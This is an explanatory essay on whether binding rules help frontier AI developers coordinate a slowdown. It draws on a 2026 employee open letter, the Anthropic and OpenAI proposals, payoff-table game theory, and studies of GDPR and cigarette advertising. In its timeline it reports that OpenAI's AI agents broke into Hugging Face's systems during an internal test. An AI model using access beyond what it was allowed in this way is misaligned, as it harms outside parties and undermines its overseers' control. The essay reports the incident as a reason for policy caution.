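# Can regulation help AI developers coordinate, or does it only constrain them?

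## Why a developer that wants to slow down may not do so alone

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train AI models that are at or near the highest capability yet reached. In 2026, many senior people at these frontier developers began saying publicly that the work may have to slow down so that safety research can keep up. They call this pacing, which means that the models' capabilities would grow more slowly but development would not stop. They also say that no company can realistically slow down much by itself.

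As of early December 2026, no federal statute in the United States requires AI developers to slow down. On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published calls for limits within hours of each other, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, described the result of eleven weeks of such appeals as "no new laws, no real enforcement". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier AI bills, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. They regard one of these, the draft SAFE AI Act, as the first to deal directly with pace. But the Associated Press reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that lawmakers have not agreed on which ideas belong in a final law. It also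 cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast".

The closest measure already in force is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, describe its framework as voluntary. The government asks developers for access to their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release. Tom's Hardware reported that developers do not need a licence.

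### The letter of July 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, staff at AI companies warn that each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. They write that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. If the companies succeed, capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and society may then need the option to buy time. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

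The open letter asks for a way to slow down but takes no position on when to use it. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credits much of the letter's support to this, since people could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies.

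A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved on the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories include 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August Willison gave the total as 1,324. The seniority of some signatories is more impressive than their number. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but a tally that thezvi reprinted, with staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent. The letter is good evidence that many senior people see the same trap, but only weak evidence of what employees who did not sign think.

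The signatories also disagree with one another. Seventy of them left public comments, which akrolsmir also preserved. Danny Sawyer of Google expects deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding oversight now because she considers the risks too serious to leave to voluntary commitments.

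Others had a particular fear when they signed. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI described his endorsement as conflicted because he firmly opposes regulatory capture, in which an industry, or part of it, shapes its own regulation to serve itself. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many slowdown proposals would concentrate control of AI. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, does not want the United States to slow while competitors advance. His colleague Alex Zhao thinks coordination between American labs is feasible and considers an arms race with China the larger threat. Outside the companies, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the whole letter understates the danger.

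### July to December 2026

The letter appeared a week after an accident that had alarmed much of the industry, and several attempts at restraint followed it.

- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by Anthropic (30 July), Meta (5 August) and Google (18 September).
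- 23 July: Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, under which the Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. In late November it was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
- 28 July: The employees published their letter.
- 12 September: Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower growth in capabilities. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed within hours.
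- September: OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra.
- 29 September: Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.
- Mid-October: The White House's AI task force adopted its charter, as reported by Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.
- 3 November: Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they take over in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.
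- 30 November: Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI called for shared standards.
- 3 December: The task force and the accord's signatories set their first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives them as 31 December for hiring an outside auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal controls.

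### What there is to coordinate on

Coordination here means that developers adjust their conduct to one another's, with or without a signed agreement, so that all do better than they would by acting separately. Mutual restraint is a demanding form of coordination in which each developer slows down or takes a burdensome precaution on the understanding that the others do too. A binding rule is a legal requirement with a penalty for breaking it, which excludes promises, even those that chief executives sign at the White House. A credible rule is a binding rule that the companies under it expect the authorities to enforce against everyone. A statute whose fines nobody collects is binding but not credible, so a developer can learn little from it about what its rivals will do.

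People who argue about "coordination" often mean different things by it. The mildest form is sharing safety information, such as how an accident happened or how fast models are improving. OpenAI has begun to publish how its models' perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) changes over time. Sharing this reveals something to competitors, but the company keeps its competitive position.

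Common safety standards require more. Every developer would have to pass comparable tests, or have comparable safeguards, before it trains or releases a model. That takes money and time, though a company that meets the standard quickly can still move quickly. Limits on the pace of development require the most, because a company has to give up its lead. Amodei combines standards and limits on the rate of progress in a single step of his plan, and adds that some forms of coordination useful for pacing are "legally challenging" without government support. The legal issue here is antitrust law.

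The last two can overlap. If a standard bars a developer from exceeding some level of capability until its safeguards are good enough, and those safeguards take a year to build, the standard also limits the developer's pace for that year. The distinction still matters for judging any rule. Someone can support sharing accident reports and oppose every limit on pace, and evidence that companies exchange information is weak evidence that they would give up a lead.

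### Two games

Game theory has two standard explanations for why a developer might race even though it would prefer that nobody did, and they call for different remedies. Suppose two developers in the same position can each hold back or race. The table shows how good each outcome is for one of them, on an invented scale that takes in profit, standing and the chance of avoiding a disaster. Higher numbers are better.

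| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 8 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 10 in the prisoner's dilemma, 7 in the assurance game | 3 |

If its rival holds back, a developer earns 10 by racing and 8 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer earns 3 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so both developers race and get 3 each, though they would get 8 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trusting the rival does not solve it. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back earns 8*p* on average and racing earns 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 7*p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is greater than 3, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so a developer would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

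If the value of racing alone falls from 10 to 7, perhaps because a lone racer is more likely to cause an accident that ruins it too, each developer wants to do whatever the other does. If the rival holds back, holding back earns 8 and racing earns 7. If the rival races, racing earns 3 and holding back earns 0. This is an assurance game, in which the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. If a developer puts probability *p* on its rival holding back, holding back is worth 8*p* and racing is worth 7*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 4*p*. The two are equal when *p* = 0.75, so a developer holds back only if it thinks its rival is at least 75% likely to do the same. At 70% it races, and so does a rival that reasons the same way, even though both like mutual restraint best.

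In the prisoner's dilemma, a rule has to change the payoffs. If the penalty for racing averages more than 2 points, a developer does better to hold back when its rival holds back. If it averages more than 3 points, the developer does better to hold back whatever the rival does. In the assurance game, both developers already want to hold back together and lack only confidence in each other. A rule helps there if it raises each developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back above 75%. A modest rule that everyone expects the government to enforce may do more than a severe one that nobody expects it to enforce. Something short of a law, such as inspections whose reports both developers trust, might also help.

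The two jobs overlap, because making racing alone less rewarding also reduces the trust that restraint requires. If *T* is the payoff to racing alone and the other numbers stay the same, the confidence a developer needs is 3/(11 − *T*). That is 50% when *T* is 5, 75% when *T* is 7, and 100% when *T* is 8, the border of the prisoner's dilemma.

The more rivals a developer has, the more confident it must be that each one will hold back before it does so itself. Suppose it has four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of holding back, and restraint fails if any one of them races. The chance that all four hold back is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66%. That is below the 75% the developer needs, so it races.

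It is unclear whether the real companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the former, but some of what insiders say fits the latter better. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote beside his signature that coordination becomes possible once people at all the labs, in China and the US, see that the others also want to slow down. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, writing for OpenAI, complain that they make consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs work to comparable standards. A company in an assurance game would make that complaint, but so would one in a prisoner's dilemma, since a company that meant to race regardless would still like its rivals to hold back.

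What companies do is better evidence, and they do sometimes slow down alone. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which fits the table. Anthropic's delay fits less well. On the day Amodei announced it, the company's shares rose 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading, less than two weeks after a stock market debut, cannot show that investors liked the delay itself, but it makes it hard to insist that holding back alone always earns a zero. The length of the delay matters too. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can apparently withstand a pause well inside that margin. A pause of a year would use up the whole lead, and these examples don't show that a company could withstand that alone.

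Some people argue that binding rules make restraint possible, because they reduce what a developer gains by racing alone and give it reason to expect that its rivals will hold back too. Others think rules mainly burden the companies they cover. President Trump, who according to the Associated Press sees the industry as critical to global competition, has bristled at anything that might hinder it. Others object that rules protect incumbents. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", with fixed costs that large labs can absorb but small firms cannot. Still others think companies can coordinate without binding law. Amodei (2026) partly agrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that competition for talent and customers pushes rivals to copy a careful company's practices.

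## The case that binding rules make mutual restraint possible

Amodei does not expect imitation to be enough. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argues that compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicines, because a single company that ignores good practice could endanger the public. VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." In his September essay, Amodei also argues that companies that slow down together gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

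On this view, a rule mostly helps companies that already want to hold back do so. A penalty could reduce the gain from racing, a requirement that covers everyone could make each developer more confident in the others, and a legal duty could give managers a reason for going slower when investors want speed.

### What a penalty changes

In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, two developers get 8 points each if both hold back and 3 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and its rival gets 0. If the law penalises racing, a developer's choice also depends on the expected penalty, *x*, which is the chance that the authorities catch and punish it multiplied by the size of the punishment. For example, a 25% chance of losing 10 points is an expected penalty of 2.5 points.

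The penalty, *x*, reduces the payoff to racing whether the rival races or holds back. If a developer believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is still worth 8*p*, but racing is now worth 3 + 7*p* − *x*. The developer therefore holds back if *p* is greater than 3 − *x*.

| Expected penalty | Racing alone earns | Racing together earns | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|---|
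| 0 | 10 | 3 | Both race and get 3 each |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | Both race and get 2 each |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | Each holds back if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to |
| 3.5 | 6.5 | −0.5 | Both hold back and get 8 each |

At a penalty of 1, both developers still race and are poorer for it, so a critic would be right to call the rule only a tax on AI development. At 2.5, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, because racing alone (7.5) is now worse than holding back together (8). Mutual restraint is possible, but the developers may still race if they distrust each other. Above 3, holding back is best whatever the rival does, so neither developer needs to trust the other. Since nobody then races, no fines are collected, and a regulator in this model that collects a lot of fines has set them too low.

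Holding back in the way the law prescribes also requires tests, paperwork and staff. Suppose these take 1 point off a developer's payoff. Holding back is then worth 8*p* − 1, and a developer chooses it only if *p* is greater than 4 − *x*. The penalty must now exceed 3 for restraint to be possible at all, and 4 for restraint to be best regardless of what the rival does. Both thresholds are 1 point higher than before.

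So the penalty of 2.5 that worked before now fails. Both developers race and end up with 0.5 each, instead of the 3 they would have had with no rule. A penalty of 3.5 makes restraint possible again, at 50% confidence. Two developers who hold back then get 7 each, which is 1 less than if restraint were free but 4 more than with no rule. The rule both burdens the developers and helps them coordinate, and a small difference in the penalty may determine whether it leaves them better or worse off.

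The effect of a compliance cost also depends on who bears it. If developers that race have to pay it too, as they would for a report that every company must file, it reduces the payoffs from racing and restraint equally, and the thresholds go back to 2 and 3. Such a cost makes everyone poorer but doesn't discourage restraint. A cost does discourage restraint if a company can avoid it by breaking the rule.

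### Confidence in the rival

With a penalty between 2 and 3, restraint still depends on what the developers expect of each other. A common rule helps because each developer knows that its rival faces the same penalty. It then has to judge only whether the rival can do the same arithmetic and believes that the government will enforce the law, not whether the rival has goodwill.

That second belief is essential. Suppose the authorities enforce a penalty of 3.5 against one developer and never against the other. The first holds back, because racing against a racing rival would earn it −0.5, while holding back earns 0. The other races and earns 10. A severe law enforced against only one side therefore produces the outcome a careful developer fears most, which is holding back while its rival races.

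This helps explain why people who make the argument put so much emphasis on how many developers the rules cover. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Amodei wrote earlier in 2026 that the risks call for both voluntary action by companies and government actions "that bind everyone". *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start. A national government can at least penalise the companies within its own borders.

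At least one developer has described itself as a player in an assurance game. Another Lawfare article cites a market-leading company as saying it expects it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Its managers lose little by saying so while no such arrangement exists. Still, if the statement is sincere, the company has the preference that developers would need for a common, enforceable rule to work with a moderate penalty.

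Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, worked out the general form of this reasoning in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They define a company as cooperating if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in making its systems safe, secure and socially beneficial, however hard it competes on everything else. They assume that a company cooperates when the expected value of cooperating exceeds that of defecting, the same comparison as in the example. Five factors then favour cooperation.

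| Factor | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | More confidence that the rival will hold back | A higher *p* |
| Shared upside | A better outcome when both hold back | More than 8 |
| Low exposure | A smaller loss from holding back alone | More than 0 |
| Low advantage | A smaller gain from racing alone | Less than 10 |
| Shared downside | A worse outcome when both race | Less than 3 |

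According to Askell and colleagues, government regulation mainly affects low advantage and shared downside, either by removing the option to skimp on safety or by making it more expensive. The fine in the example makes skimping more expensive, which lowers the payoffs of 10 and 3.

A well-designed rule could probably change the other three as well. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of an EU directive that required electronics manufacturers to use lead-free solder if they wanted to sell in the EU. A manufacturer that complied had low exposure to one that did not, because the other could not sell there. The paper also points out that airlines benefit commercially from governments' vigilance about safety, which is a shared upside. Askell and colleagues note that trust moves together with incentives.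 If a developer can see that its rival has less to gain by racing, it has more reason to trust the rival, and a rival that notices this can be more trusting in return. Distrust can build in the same way.

Their best evidence that rules matter is a comparison with pharmaceuticals, where speed to market is also valuable but companies don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces have together made safety failures expensive for the companies responsible. This is reasonable, but it rests on plausibility, and the comparison can't show how much regulators contributed relative to courts and customers.

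The paper has no data on AI companies, and it acknowledges what its model leaves out. The model assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which may not be true. It also treats cooperation as all or nothing and assumes each company can see exactly what the other is doing. But the model covers only a single round, which makes cooperation look harder than it is. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward restraint and retaliate against racing, which sometimes turns a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game, even without a law.

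### An answer for investors

Managers decide whether a developer slows down, and the table leaves out the people they answer to. Suppose the developers are already in the assurance game in which racing alone earns 7 and a developer needs 75% confidence that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Suppose too that investors blame managers who give up ground by choice, which lowers the managers' payoff from holding back by 1.5 points. The managers would then race even if they were certain that the rival would hold back, because racing would earn them 7 and holding back 6.5.

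If the law requires every developer to slow down, managers can tell investors that they had no choice and that competitors are in the same position. If investors accept this, the 1.5 points come back and the confidence needed falls to 75% again, even without counting a fine. Askell and colleagues similarly say that an actor might deliberately create an incentive for itself in order to commit to a course of action. A manager who lobbies for a binding rule may be doing this.

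The evidence for this channel is thinner than for the other two. Amodei came close to describing it in a June 2025 newspaper article, which CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* summarises. He wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already disclosing how they tested their models, but that corporate incentives to do so might change as the models became more powerful, and legislation might then be needed to keep the disclosures coming. He wrote about corporate incentives in general and did not single out investors.

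Before its Nasdaq debut in November 2026, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. The company evidently thinks the two can conflict, but its warning also shows that managers can prepare investors for restraint without a statute. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, so its managers may have less need to cite a legal requirement as an excuse for restraint than those of an ordinary company. That excuse would matter most at a developer whose investors bought shares expecting speed and heard no such warning.

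### Hockey helmets and cigarette advertising

The idea that people may want a rule imposed on themselves long predates the argument about AI. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, a 1973 paper by the economist Thomas Schelling, opens with professional ice hockey players who went without helmets although they knew it was dangerous. One player said he wore no helmet because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind if the league made everybody wear one.

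The player's remark fits the argument for binding rules, but what happened afterwards fits it less well. When the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, most players already wore them, and the rule applied only to players new to the league. This looks more like an assurance game, in which each player who put on a helmet made it easier for the next to do so, than a prisoner's dilemma that only a rule could end. The rule was also very easy to enforce, since a referee can see from across the rink whether a player is wearing a helmet.

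Cigarette advertising offers a closer parallel, with large companies, a national law and money at stake. Congress banned cigarette commercials from American television and radio from January 1971. In the account often taught in game theory, advertising mostly moved smokers from one brand to another, so each company had to spend because the others did, and the ban let all of them stop at once. Their total advertising spending fell by at least a fifth in 1971, but the companies moved their money into print, billboards and promotions, and by the middle of the decade they were spending more than before the ban. Shi Qi studied this fall and recovery in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (2013).

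Economists who have studied profits mostly find that the ban did not harm the companies and may have helped them. Mitchell and Mulherin (1988), in *Finessing the Political System*, reported that investors in tobacco companies gained from the ban. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, reported higher profit margins afterwards.

The studies differ over the reason. Eckard argues that competition weakened because new brands found it harder to win customers without television, and market shares stabilized. Hamilton, writing in 1972, pointed to the loss of most anti-smoking messages, which broadcasters had been required to carry to balance the commercials until those ended in 1971. He thought the messages had reduced smoking more than the commercials had increased it. If either is right, some of the companies' gain did not come from escaping an advertising race.

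The case therefore supports a modest version of the claim. A binding rule can stop rivals from competing in one expensive way, at least for a time, and leave them no worse off. But companies with a reason to compete will look for a way that the rule does not cover. Ending a race may also do nothing for the public. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with price wars, which companies would love to end but customers would not. Mutual restraint among AI developers is attractive to outsiders only if it reduces the risk that developers impose on other people, and not just the effort they make for their customers.

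### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November contains the most detailed recent proposal by the head of a frontier developer. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI give matching accounts of the five principles he wants in legislation. The principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

- **Risk assessment:** A company would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when it begins training it and when it begins using it internally, as well as before release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
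- **Testing and audits:** Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
- **A waiting period:** For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to help build the next frontier models, though it could use it for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
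- **Pacing:** Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. An agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei suggests no values. He prefers this to a cap on computing power.

Risk assessments and embedded evaluators work mainly by building confidence, since they show developers and the public what rival companies are doing. Disclosure alone does little to penalize a company that races. Testing and pacing thresholds work through penalties, because a company that has spent a fortune on a model and is then barred from releasing it loses much of what it hoped to gain by hurrying. Amodei also wants to keep existing liability law, under which a company that obeyed the regulations could still have to pay for harm caused by its negligence. This raises the expected penalty for carelessness.

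The waiting period is the most relevant of the five to the argument about coordination. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, believes it is the first such proposal from the chief executive of a frontier lab. The proposal targets full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei says models cannot do this yet but could soon.

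Suppose one developer finishes a powerful model 60 days before its closest rival. Without a rule, it can immediately use the model to help develop the next one, and its lead may grow. If a rule makes every developer wait 75 days before using a new model this way, the rival finishes its own model before the leader's wait is over, then begins its own 75-day wait. The leader keeps its 60-day lead but can't use the new model to extend it while it waits. The rule therefore removes much of the advantage of finishing first without changing who is ahead. If the leader waited alone, its rival could start using a comparable model 15 days before it did.

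Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, and Amodei is asking the law to impose a wait four to six times as long on everyone. He says the company may lengthen its own wait over time, and he may have other reasons for starting small. But the gap is what one would expect from a developer willing to do more if its rivals have to do it too.

The cigarette companies' move into other media suggests a weakness in the plan. A developer barred from using its newest model to build the next one can still hire more researchers, buy more computing power or make more use of its older models. The wait would slow one source of progress, which Amodei considers the most dangerous, but could shift money to the others. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects that nothing in the plan would stop progress from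 "dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

thezvi supports requiring risk reports but doubts that the requirement would constrain companies. He thinks a company could comply with the law while disclosing little, and points out that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for a California statute, SB 53, and another for its own use. If he is right, the parts of the plan that rely on confidence would produce less of it than their titles suggest, because a developer that knows how easily it could write an empty report will not be reassured by a rival's.

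### OpenAI's shared limits

OpenAI's statement of the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, uses much of the same reasoning but does not ask for a law. In it, Altman and Brockman propose two principles for common standards. The first is that AI systems' intelligence relative to people should be limited, though the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people's own capabilities grow. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate that their safeguards are good enough before going past each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. They would measure capability by perplexity and other tests.

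They say shared standards are essential so that progress can continue without putting more cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage". This argument relies almost entirely on the second channel, confidence in rivals. But the statement mentions no legislation, regulator or penalty. Common standards and a common yardstick might be enough in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot", and those details include who enforces the limits.

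OpenAI has been more specific before. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, backed by a new international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws, according to Khan (2026) in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. So the company does not object to law as such, but it has not said what should happen to a developer that ignores its newest and most demanding idea.

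If developers prefer mutual restraint to a race, they should want a rule strong enough to bring it about, and they should lobby for one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, praises Amodei's essay but says that Anthropic has so far supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed a risk of imminent catastrophic harm. In the terms of the example, the company was asking for a small *x*. Bullock believes that Anthropic wants to race with as little oversight as possible, though a company might also back a weak bill because it thinks nothing stronger can pass. He proposes a test that could distinguish these motives, in which someone writes the strong bill that the essay describes and Anthropic then says publicly whether it supports it.

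## The case that regulation mainly slows and burdens

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, would probably see support for a strong bill as a mistake, whereas Bullock treats it as a sign of good faith. In testimony to a House subcommittee in May 2025, Thierer asked whether AI would be "born free" or start out in a regulatory cage. He credits Congress's light touch in the 1990s for a digital economy that by 2022 accounted for over $4 trillion of gross output and 8.9 million American jobs. He thinks Europe wrecked its digital sector with over-regulation and that American states are starting to copy its approach.

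Europe does lag, but regulation is only one possible reason. Another is a shortage of venture capital, which would make it hard for start-ups to grow under any rules. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that venture capital investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU over the past decade, against 0.7% in the United States.

### How a rule becomes a brake

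The most obvious burden of regulation is delay. Suppose a new model would be worth $10 billion a month to its users. A rule that delays it by six months costs them $60 billion. To be worthwhile, the delay must cut the chance of a $3 trillion disaster by at least 2 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones. But the losses from delay are easy to overlook, because people who would have benefited from, say, an earlier medicine rarely find out, while the victims of an accident usually do. Thierer lists slower growth, poorer health and lost chances to learn among the downsides of regulating AI.

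Compliance is also partly a fixed cost, which weighs more on small companies. If reports cost $5 million a year, they take 1% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million and half at one that earns $10 million. This is why Thierer asks Congress to picture an entrepreneur in a dorm room facing hundreds of different definitions and requirements, and why critics complain that rules protect incumbents.

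Legislators have tried to spare small developers by aiming frontier AI laws at large ones. California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue (Mondaq, *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update*, 2026). Still, *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) reports that start-ups dispute whether revenue exemptions spare them. They could be right, since small companies build on large companies' products and have to adapt when the terms change. Jia and colleagues report that under the EU's privacy law, young companies depended on how the big platforms chose to comply, and many platforms announced this only around the day the law took effect.

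Rules also become outdated. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, complains that many bills treat AI as a single, static technology and lack sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations could become outdated too, because the law will not cover equally dangerous models if developers learn to train them with a tenth of the computing power.

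Regulators also know less than developers about what to require. Arbel (2026), a law professor who wants more safety work, concedes much of this in *Catalytic Regulation*. He writes that scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise with a model's general capability, so progress in capability can be mistaken for progress in safety. He also says that nobody yet has the AI equivalent of the three-point seat belt. Amodei himself, in an essay that Frazier quotes, warned that when a technology moves fast it is "very easy to set rules about the wrong things".

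This objection is much stronger against rules that require a particular safeguard than against rules that require developers to disclose their test results. A regulator has to know that a safeguard works before requiring it. Requiring disclosure doesn't take that knowledge, and the regulator may learn enough from the results to write a better rule later. Frazier would leave most AI alone but allow intervention against proven risks at the frontier, so he and supporters of frontier rules disagree largely about how much proof to wait for.

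### Privacy law and the missing apps

The best measurements of how regulation affects innovation come from outside AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 25 May 2018, restricts how companies use personal data, with fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the existing apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%.

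The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps, so the decline wasn't limited to apps that few people wanted. Developers can't easily tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages launches also prevents some hits. Using a model of how people choose among apps, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the value users get from apps would fall by 32% in the long run, or by 17.5% if developers can partly predict which apps will do well.

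They also tried to estimate the dollar value of the privacy gain. Apps asked for an average of 1.42 privacy-sensitive permissions before the law and 1.32 afterwards. A typical user has 45 apps, and earlier research suggests that each such permission costs a user between $0.25 and $2.50 a year. The improvement is therefore worth between $1.13 and $11.25 per person per year, compared with a loss of $28.74 from the missing apps.

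This apparent loss rests on a shaky comparison. If the fall in value is 17.5%, the cost drops to about $16, much nearer the top of the range for the benefit. Janßen and colleagues have little confidence in their dollar figure for what apps are worth. Their calculation also leaves out the value of other parts of the law, such as the right to have personal data erased. And because the GDPR covers any app with European users, they found few unaffected apps for comparison and relied mainly on the change over time. They hesitate to say whether the law was a good idea. In their survey of about 650 German app developers, most complained of administrative burdens, yet 61% thought the GDPR was an effective way to protect data.

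Research on investment has a better comparison group. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, monthly deals for EU start-ups fell by 26.1% relative to American ones. Some of the money may have moved to American start-ups, in which case the gap overstates the total loss.

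In their 2025 follow-up, Jia and colleagues found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63%. Deals by EU investors fell by 12.98%, which was not statistically significant. American and European investors also became more likely to invest together, as one would expect if the Americans wanted a partner who understood the local rules. Neither study measures privacy, so neither could have found that the law's privacy benefits outweighed the lost investment.

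Uncertainty probably caused some of the damage. INFORMS cites investors' doubts about what counted as compliance and differences between national enforcement authorities. The same doubts would weaken a rule meant to help AI developers coordinate, because a developer that doesn't know what the rule requires can't predict how its rivals will comply.

### French firms with 49 employees

A French company that reaches 50 employees must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll and set up a health and safety committee, among other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, reasoned that companies just below the threshold would be reluctant to invent things that made them grow. They found that the share of companies with patents dropped just below 50 employees. They also found that companies generally patented more when demand rose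 in their export markets for reasons outside their control, but that this response was much weaker just below the threshold.

In their model, the burden is equivalent to a 2.6% tax on profits. They estimate that it reduces innovation across the economy by 5.7%, cuts annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%, and lowers welfare by at least 2.2%. A revenue threshold in an AI law, such as SB 53's $500 million, could give companies just below it a similar reason to stay small.

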